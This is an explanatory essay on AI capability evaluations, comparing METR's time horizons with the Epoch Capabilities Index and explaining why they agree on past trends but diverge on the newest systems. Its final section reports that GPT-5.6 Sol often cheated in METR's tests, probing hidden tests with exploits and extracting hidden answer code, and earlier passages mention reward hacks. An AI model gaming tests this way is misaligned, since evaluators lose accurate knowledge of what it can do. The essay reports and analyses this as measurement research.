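# Reporting capability evaluations that agree on past progress but disagree on the current level

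## What capability evaluations estimate

A capability evaluation is a test used to estimate what an AI system can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completes software tasks about 12 hours long half the time. Eight months later, OpenAI's coding agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

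Capability evaluations disagree much less about earlier years. The two best-known measures are METR's time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of task, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per AI system from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, tried to predict METR's horizons from its own capability scores. It fitted a straight line to about 60% of the AI systems that METR had measured, using a logarithmic scale of hours, and checked it on the rest. The fit was close (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Knowing how test results are turned into a single number helps explain why methods that agree so well about older AI systems can disagree about the newest ones.

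### From pass rates to a figure

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Averaging on this logarithmic scale keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

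The AI system then attempts each task several times, because it can pass on one run and fail on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six as the usual number of runs per task. During a run, the AI system works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, handles its memory and prompts it to continue. METR chooses a harness for each AI system using a small set of practice tasks, and sets limits on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that an AI system reads and writes.

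The UK's AI Security Institute, which measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, allows 2.5 million tokens per task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the institute expects that without this cap, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a horizon reliably. So a capability figure always describes an AI system in a particular harness with a particular budget, even when the chart shows only the system's name.

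An automatic scorer then marks each of METR's runs as pass or fail. Human reviewers check the runs flagged as possible reward hacks, in which the AI system gets a passing score without doing the work, and change any scores they think are wrong.

A capability evaluation produces a table of pass rates. The plain average of these rates is not very useful because it depends on the mix of tasks. Adding fifty one-minute tasks to the suite raises every AI system's average, even though none of the systems has improved. The statistical model is meant to remove this effect.

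### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure. Its formula is

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and p(success) is the chance that the AI system completes it. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. The 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, so the odds of success are (h/t)^β, which is easier to use.

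An AI system with a 4-hour horizon and β = 0.6 has odds of 4^0.6, or about 2.3 to 1, of succeeding on a 1-hour task, which is a 70% chance. On a 16-hour task, the odds are 2.3 to 1 against, or a 30% chance. The two probabilities are equally far from 50% because both task lengths differ from the horizon by a factor of four. With a steeper slope, β = 1, the same horizon would give 80% and 20%.

The 80% horizon needs no further data. A success chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so one sets (h/t)^β = 4 and solves for t:

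80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is 24 minutes for the AI system with β = 0.6 and one hour for the one with β = 1. Two AI systems can therefore share a 50% horizon and still differ by a factor of 2.5 in the length of task they complete 80% of the time. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are roughly 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a β close to 0.6. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) observes that Opus 4.6 is slightly above METR's trend line at 50% and on it, or a little below, at 80%.

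METR fits h and β separately for each AI system, choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen near-copies counts as four tasks.

A horizon is not how long an AI system can work unattended, since an agent usually finishes a 2-hour task in far less than two hours. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of passing every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

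Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon's estimand, which is the statistical term for the exact quantity a figure is meant to estimate. Suppose tasks come from a distribution 𝒟. For one AI system, let p(t) be the average chance of success over all tasks in 𝒟 that take a person time t. If p(t) falls as t grows, the q-time horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = q. The 50% and 80% horizons are the cases q = 0.5 and q = 0.8.

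The most important part of this definition is 𝒟. A different kind of task gives a different estimand, even if people still call it "the time horizon". METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, with different absolute horizons. The figures at the start of this section show how big the gap can be. A 12-hour horizon with β = 0.6 implies about a 70% chance of success on a 3-hour task, while OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. These figures are for different AI systems doing different work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while OpenAI's come from its researchers' actual jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes gaps of this kind as evidence that METR's chart overstates what AI systems can do. They are certainly evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of any kind of work, which METR itself warns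 against.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI starts with existing scores, some from its own tests and others from developers and public leaderboards. Each score comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while. Epoch AI explains that bad and terrible AI systems both score 0%, good and excellent ones both score 100%, and systems move quickly through the useful range in between.

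The remedy is to estimate the ability of the AI systems and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. For AI system m on benchmark b, Ho and colleagues assume

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the AI system's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for all the Cs, Ds and αs together, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The paper's data were 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairings had no score.

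AI systems with scores on several benchmarks make up for the missing scores of others. Suppose one AI system scored 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one. Given the two benchmarks' slopes, these scores determine how much harder the new one is. A second AI system that took only the old benchmark and a third that took only the new one can then go on the same scale. If no AI system had taken both benchmarks, one could raise or lower the new benchmark's difficulty and the capabilities of the systems connected with it by any shared amount, and the predictions would fit just as well. This is why Ho and colleagues left out AI systems with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

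Even when every benchmark is linked to the others, the data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D the same, so no predicted score changes. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. The paper gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

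Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 2.65 or 150 can't be interpreted alone. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. An AI system's score can also change without retesting, because Epoch refits all scores as new results arrive.

This flexibility requires assuming that one number can represent everything an AI system is good at. Ho and colleagues know that this assumption is false and examine where it fails. Claude systems did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The ECI estimates a system's position on a scale defined by this particular collection of benchmarks. The scale covers more kinds of work than METR's suite but has no natural unit such as hours.

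### Trend, level and rate

People who compare capability figures often confuse three quantities. The past trend is how fast capability grew over a period of years. The current level is how capable the newest AI systems are. The recent rate is how fast capability has grown over the last few months. The three methods below and their numbers are invented, and all three methods give 50% time horizons.

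| Method | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | July 2026 (current level) | Past trend, to Jan 2026 | Recent rate, since Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 min | 2 h | 8 h | 16 h | doubles every 6 months | doubles every 6 months |
| B | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 8 h | doubles every 6 months | doubles every 6 months |
| C | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | doubles every 6 months | doubles every 3 months |

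A, B and C agree on the past trend. A and B also agree on the recent rate, but they differ by a factor of two on the current level, as they did at every earlier date. A and C give the same current level, but only C shows that progress has sped up. B and C match in every cell before the newest AI system.

The pattern of A and B appears whenever one method's task lengths are all too long by the same factor. Every horizon is then too long by that factor, which raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found something close to this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

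METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, estimates a rate of improvement. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of their successors), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. These figures don't give a time horizon for any AI system, so someone who thinks METR's time horizons are 50% too long could still accept them.

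The rate also depends on which AI systems are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public systems alone could instead show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased systems rule this out.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the period measured. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch's by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates do not necessarily contradict each other, because the periods only partly overlap and the indices differ.

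### What a 95% interval covers

Published figures usually come with a confidence interval. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If researchers could repeat a whole study many times with fresh samples and compute a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value of the estimand.

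METR cannot repeat the study, so it simulates repetitions with a technique called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random from its suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits h and β to each simulated data set and measures how widely the results vary. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite and in how the runs went. In its March 2026 research note, METR names the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty.

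The same procedure treats the human times as exact, though METR estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. That figure doesn't include errors that push all the times the same way, or the effect of how people who tried a task and failed are treated. Counting their attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The procedure also treats the shape of the curve, the harness and the scoring rules as fixed.

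Resampling the tasks also can't expose mistakes in the fitting procedure, because every resampled data set goes through the same fit. In March 2026, METR removed a term from its procedure that had been flattening the curves by accident, and some recent 50% horizons fell by as much as 20%.

Two methods can therefore produce intervals that do not overlap even though neither is wrong, because each interval surrounds the quantity its own method estimates. The error bars on a chart may also represent different things. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, an error bar shows how far one can move an AI system's estimated capability before the statistical model's misfit to the data grows by 5%. This is a useful check on how firmly the scores determine the estimate, but the bar has no confidence level, such as 95%.

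## Why agreement about the past does not settle the present

For AI systems released up to 2025, METR's time horizon and the ECI agree well. It is natural to infer that either one will do for the newest systems too. Written out in full, the inference needs five premises:

1. The two measures gave closely matching results for AI systems released up to 2025.
2. Measures match that closely only when both have small errors.
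3. METR and Epoch AI can measure the newest AI systems about as precisely as the older ones.
4. The newest AI systems have roughly the same mix of strengths as the older ones.
5. The newest published scores will not change much.

If all five premises hold, either measure gives the current level to within a small error. The match is well established, but the other four are doubtful.

### A shared trend inflates correlation

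Correlation measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. It depends on both the errors in the figures and how much the things being measured vary. Readings from two bathroom scales that are each wrong by a few kilograms will correlate almost perfectly across a family that includes a baby and a grandfather, but hardly at all across a group of jockeys of nearly equal weight.

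Capability measures work the same way. Let T be an AI system's place on the long-run trend, counted in doublings of the time horizon. One measure gives T plus an error, and the other gives T plus a different error. Across the AI systems compared, T has variance V. Each error has variance σ² and is independent of T and of the other error. The only thing the two measures have in common is then T, so their covariance is V. Each measure has a variance of V + σ². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (SDs) gives the correlation:

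ρ = V / (V + σ²).

Suppose the errors have an SD of one doubling, so each measure is typically wrong by a factor of two. The table shows the correlation for four groups of AI systems, each spread evenly over a range of horizons that ends at 12 hours.

| SD of the trend, in doublings | Range of horizons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 seconds to 12 hours | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6 minutes to 12 hours | 0.80 |
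| 1 | 1.1 hours to 12 hours | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 hours to 12 hours | 0.33 |

The measures are equally good in every row. The gap between them has an SD of √2 doublings, or a factor of about 2.7, whether the correlation is 0.94 or 0.33. A gap of that size hardly matters for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the newest AI system has a horizon of 15 hours or 40.

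Epoch AI found a similar effect in its own data. It calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place AI systems. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates raise these correlations, and gives METR's horizons as an example. They cover AI systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and systems that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only AI systems released since December 2024, a period short enough that different benchmarks can rank them differently.

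The formula also assumes the errors are independent. If both measures are wrong in the same direction, they correlate more strongly without being more accurate. This may have happened in 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score speeds up by 90% in April 2024, and METR's horizon shows an acceleration of 40% that October. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that one artefact could explain both accelerations. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the ECI added many new reasoning benchmarks from 2024 onwards. In both cases the later tests may separate AI systems more sharply, so the same improvement raises the score more. Steady progress could then look like an acceleration as AI systems moved from the older tests to the newer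 ones.

There is some evidence for this. On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. But the ECI includes those slopes to correct for such differences, and the essay concedes that the correction may have worked. I would treat the two accelerations as partly independent evidence at best.

### Few tasks are hard enough

Measurements become unreliable near the top of a test, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. METR evaluated an early version in March and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the result to its chart in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of these tasks takes a person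 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI.

To estimate a horizon well, METR needs many tasks longer than the horizon and many shorter ones. On ten tasks of about 16 hours each, with a slope β of 0.6, an AI system with a 16-hour horizon would pass five on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would pass seven. But luck alone moves the number of passes by about 1.6 in either direction, so ten tasks can't reliably separate two AI systems whose horizons differ by a factor of four. Extra runs help little if an AI system always passes some of the tasks and always fails others.

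Shorter tasks add some information. On 4-hour tasks, the same two AI systems would succeed 70% and 84% of the time. But these rates are evidence about a 64-hour horizon only if the fitted curve keeps its assumed shape well beyond the longest task. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a strange example of how much the curve matters. Editing METR's data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The better results on easy tasks make the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

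METR's chart also lacks some of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity and sensibly publishes only estimates it is confident in, but this leaves the fewest points for comparing the two measures at the level where people most want to compare them.

The ECI has a higher ceiling because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. But most AI systems at first score close to zero on a new benchmark, and near zero even a large change in the benchmark's difficulty barely changes the expected score. Ho and colleagues think their statistical model somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

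The ECI's intervals also get wider towards the top. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Some of this widening comes from how the scale is defined, since GPT-5's score is fixed and the scores of AI systems close to it can't vary much. Even so, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 6.4 points corresponds to more than one doubling of the time horizon.

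### New systems may differ in kind

Two accurate measures can diverge when AI systems change. Suppose one measure averages coding and mathematics, and the other covers coding alone. While both abilities grow by one doubling a year, so do both measures. Then a new AI system gains two doublings in coding and none in mathematics. The average rises by one doubling and the coding measure by two, and both are still accurate. They agreed earlier only because the two abilities had been growing at the same rate.

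The ECI and METR's horizon differ in roughly this way. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other AI systems, while a longer horizon requires more consistent success at longer coding tasks. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same benchmark data in which two components explain most of the differences between AI systems. One is general capability, and the other, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's AI systems.

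This may explain why some AI systems tie on one measure but not on the other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but in METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes and Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it is in the direction we would expect if Opus 4.5 were better at coding.

Tuning to benchmarks is a more troublesome change. Developers can train an AI system to do well on particular tests without improving its general capability, and they can choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI accepts that both could distort the ECI. It limits the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but neither step corrects for training aimed at a benchmark.

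This worry applies more strongly to the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, because it includes internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for these benchmarks, which would inflate AECI scores relative to Epoch AI's.

If developers tuned their models to specific public benchmarks, a gap would open between the ECI and METR's horizon, because METR keeps many of its tasks private. But most benchmarks, like METR's suite, consist of self-contained problems that a program can mark. Training on such problems in general could raise both measures more than it raises performance on ordinary work, and OpenAI's lower success rates on its researchers' real tasks would fit that explanation. The measures would then still agree, but both would overstate what AI systems can do at work.

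### The newest scores are provisional

Scores for new AI systems change as more results arrive. Fisheries scientists and economists have the same problem with the last few points in their own time series.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, is one example. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's figures gave it 153.99 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026, its score was 153.06, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. The score fell by less than a point, but the top of the interval fell by more than three. Anyone who relied on the earlier interval would have allowed for a much more capable system than the later data support.

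METR's figures have changed more. Its earlier task suite gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 137 minutes, and the larger suite it introduced in January 2026 gave the same model 214 minutes. This revision, a factor of nearly 1.6, is as large as many of the differences between AI systems that people argue about.

Anthropic had to correct its index too. When it first published AECI scores, with Mythos Preview, it assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two releases had that name, and Epoch AI uses the older one. Todd notes that the mistake made Anthropic's figures too high. Anthropic fixed it in its next system card, the technical report that accompanies a model release.

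New scores can also change an estimated rate of progress. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied partly on the AECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's AI systems had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of AI systems that Anthropic had not yet released. The two estimates are compatible, but a few new scores at the end of the series were enough to move the central figure.

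METR gives two reasons why even 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, the baseline period for the comparison. More complete data on the newest AI systems would not solve either problem.

### Converting index points into hours

If the two measures really were interchangeable, one could convert an ECI score into a time horizon and use it wherever METR has no reliable measurement. Ho and colleagues provide a formula for this, from the fit that gave an R² of 0.85. With C as an AI system's score on the paper's original scale,

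time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The formula predicts a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5 (C = 2.65), while METR's figure at the time was 137 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (C = 2.22), it predicts 37 minutes, while METR measured about an hour. These predictions are reasonably close given that horizons range from seconds to hours, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which of two rival AI systems is ahead.

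An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. If the horizons in the comparison had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error would be 3 × √0.15, or about 1.2 doublings, which is a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

Single benchmarks mostly do worse. Of the 38 in the paper, only 18 had enough AI systems in common with METR to allow a test, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average horizon. One might have expected it to resemble METR's suite more than most benchmarks do.

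For the public index, Epoch AI's rule of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon is simpler to use. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5. By this rule, 17 points equal 3.4 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes to about 38 hours for Astra.

Other conversion rates are just as easy to defend. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 0.84 units on the paper's original scale and is 20 points on the public scale. Using that ratio to convert the paper's formula gives about 4.5 points per doubling. Using only GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives about 4.1 points per doubling, since an earlier edition of the index put them at 125.8 and 150, and METR's horizons for them were 3.5 and 214 minutes.

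| Basis for the conversion | ECI points per doubling | Doublings from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule at launch | 5 | 3.4 | 38 hours |
| Formula of Ho and colleagues, rescaled | 4.5 | 3.8 | 50 hours |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone | 4.1 | 4.2 | 64 hours |

These horizons are calculated, not measured, and they are more sensitive to their inputs than they appear in the table. Using GPT-4's score of 126.2 points from Epoch AI's September data changes the last row to 67 hours. Starting from GPT-5's old horizon of 137 minutes reduces every result by more than a third. An error of 3 points in Astra's score, about half the width of the interval for Claude Fable 5, would multiply or divide the first result by 1.5.

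METR can't check any of these figures with its current suite, because they are all longer than the suite's longest task. Also, if nobody has specified any 64-hour tasks, a 64-hour horizon is only an extrapolation of a curve.

### What the index predicted for Mythos Preview

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* made such a prediction for Mythos Preview before METR published its result. Anthropic had printed its AECI scores as a chart without numbers, so the post read the values off the chart and fitted a straight line between them and METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The fit was nearly perfect for the 50% horizon, with an R² above 0.99. The post predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%, but warned that METR was unlikely to report a 50% horizon that high because METR lacked the tasks to measure one.

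*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from the same index but arrived at 87 hours by converting through months of progress instead of index points. One of Anthropic's estimates implied that progress had become 4.28 times as fast, so the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview counted as about 8.6 months at the earlier pace. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Yet the essay also estimates the jump at about 8 points, reading the chart by eye. By Epoch AI's rule, that is only 1.6 doublings, which would give about 36 hours.

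METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours contains 36 and 40 hours but not 87. That counts a little against the 87-hour prediction, though the upper limit of 55 hours is well beyond the longest task. The interval only weakly supports the 40-hour prediction, because it also contains 19 hours. A person would have predicted 19 hours by ignoring the index and adding two months of growth at the usual doubling time of three months. The result therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance or an ordinary one.

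The 80% horizon is a better test because METR has many tasks on both sides of 5.5 hours. For this reason, Todd, who expected about 6 hours at 80%, singled it out as the result to watch. He also pointed out that Mythos Preview looked different depending on the index. On Anthropic's index, it looked like six months of progress in two months. When outsiders rescaled Anthropic's scores to match the public ECI, they got about 161, close to Epoch AI's trend for that date.

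### How far a common factor goes

A good reply to these doubts is that the measures agree because AI systems that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, even when the subjects are as different as mathematics and coding. The combined score also predicted METR's horizons better than most single benchmarks did, as one would expect if combining many tests averages out their peculiarities and leaves something real. Ho and colleagues also predicted benchmark scores quite well from one number per AI system, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that had more than 40 scores.

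I find this convincing as evidence that a common factor exists. It does not follow that the factor settles close comparisons between new AI systems, and the earlier formula can be extended to show why. Suppose each AI system also sits somewhat above or below the trend, by an amount with variance U that both measures detect. Across the whole series the correlation is

(V + U) / (V + U + σ²).

Among AI systems released at the same time, the trend plays no part and the correlation is U / (U + σ²).

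The first row of the earlier table has V = 16 and σ² = 1. With these values and U = 0, the measures share only the trend, and their correlation is 0.941 over the whole series and zero among AI systems of the same date. With U = 1, the correlations are 0.944 and 0.5, respectively. Nobody could tell 0.941 from 0.944 in real data, so a high correlation over many years is almost useless for finding out whether two measures agree about which of today's AI systems is ahead.

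Comparing AI systems released close together is more informative. Three from the winter of 2025–26 have both an ECI in Epoch AI's September data and a horizon from METR:

| AI system | Release | ECI | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

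Both measures rank Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in the same order. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the ECI rises by 5 points and the horizon by 1.3 doublings, which is close to Epoch AI's rule. But two-thirds of the rise in the ECI comes between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, while more than three-quarters of the rise in the horizon, counted in doublings, comes between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Three AI systems with wide intervals can't prove much, but the results are consistent with a common factor that is strong enough to rank AI systems and show large gains, and too weak to determine the size of a single step.

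The factor may also depend on AI systems being built alike. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to the general factor in human intelligence tests, which exists because human brains are similar. According to the essay, results would probably correlate much less strongly if people took AI benchmarks or AI systems took human intelligence tests. On that view, the past correlations hold for language models trained in broadly similar ways, and an AI system trained very differently could score high on one measure and low on the other.

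## Checking whether the figures answer the same question

More data would close some of the gaps between capability figures, but no amount of data would close a gap between figures that estimate different things. Averaging two figures only makes sense when they estimate the same thing, so one should find out why they differ before trying to reconcile them.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two figures may measure different quantities. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, and OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that these percentages measure different things. Anthropic weights its research tasks by human working time and counts the share in which Claude did most of the task from a broad prompt.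 OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated one task a month and the agent always completed it, the result would be 100% by OpenAI's measure and close to zero by Anthropic's.

Two figures may also describe different systems under one name if the harness, token budget or release differs. Anthropic made this mistake when it attributed the score of 130 to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

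Two teams may have different data even with the same estimand and the same system, because one team may draw harder tasks or have luckier runs. Larger samples reduce this problem. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that, with the larger suite, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

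Finally, two teams may fit different statistical models to the same data. METR's March 2026 correction lowered some horizons by as much as 20% without any new runs.

### The test of unlimited data

Would the teams' figures still differ if each team could run unlimited tasks of the kind its method uses, with unlimited attempts at each task and accurate human times?

With enough tasks and runs, a gap caused by luck in the choice of tasks or in the runs would disappear. A gap caused by different statistical models would disappear too, as long as the teams read their answers directly from the data. For example, with thousands of tasks of every length, METR could find the length at which the pass rate drops to 50% by counting passes instead of fitting a curve. But if the teams are estimating different quantities or testing different systems, the gap would remain, because more data would only make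 each team's answer to its own question more precise.

Averaging two figures makes sense only if they estimate the same quantity. If both estimate θ, with independent errors of variance σ², their average also estimates θ and has variance σ²/2, so it is better than either figure alone. If they estimate different quantities, θ₁ and θ₂, their average estimates the midpoint, (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. More data bring the average closer to that midpoint, but readers want to know θ₁ or θ₂.

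The test is harder to apply to the ECI. Nobody can observe an AI system's capability C directly, because it exists only as a term in Epoch AI's equations. Changing the equations would change, to some extent, what the index measures.

A change to a test suite can also make it unclear whether two figures measure the same thing. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR enlarged its suite. If the added tasks are more of the same kind of work, only the data changed, but if they are a different kind, METR also changed the estimand. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since METR keeps many of its tasks private.

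### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same evaluation. The AI system often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public AI system it had evaluated in the same harness.

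The three horizons come from three ways of counting runs in which the AI system cheats. For tasks of a given length, let c be the share of runs with cheating and s the system's pass rate in the other runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Resulting pass rate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | (1 − c)s | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | s | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
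| Count as successes | (1 − c)s + c | over 270 hours | not given |

With c = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the pass rates are 35%, 50% and 65%. All three are equal only if the AI system never cheats. The three horizons would still differ if METR had unlimited data and knew c and s exactly, so they estimate different quantities. The geometric mean of the horizons is about 60 hours, which isn't the horizon under any of the three rules.

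The figure of 11.3 hours is the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes by permitted means half the time, which is what an employer who would throw away a cheated result needs to know. The figure of over 270 hours counts passes by any means, so it depends on how easy the tests are to exploit as well as on skill in software engineering. Counting cheated passes can also leave an AI system with no 50% horizon, because if it cheated successfully on half of all long tasks, its pass rate would never fall below 50%.

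The figure of 71 hours describes only the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol did not cheat. Treating it as the horizon the AI system would have if it could not cheat assumes that the system would have done as well in the discarded runs as it did in the other runs on tasks of the same length. An AI system that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have failed most of the discarded runs without cheating, so leaving them out would make it look too capable.

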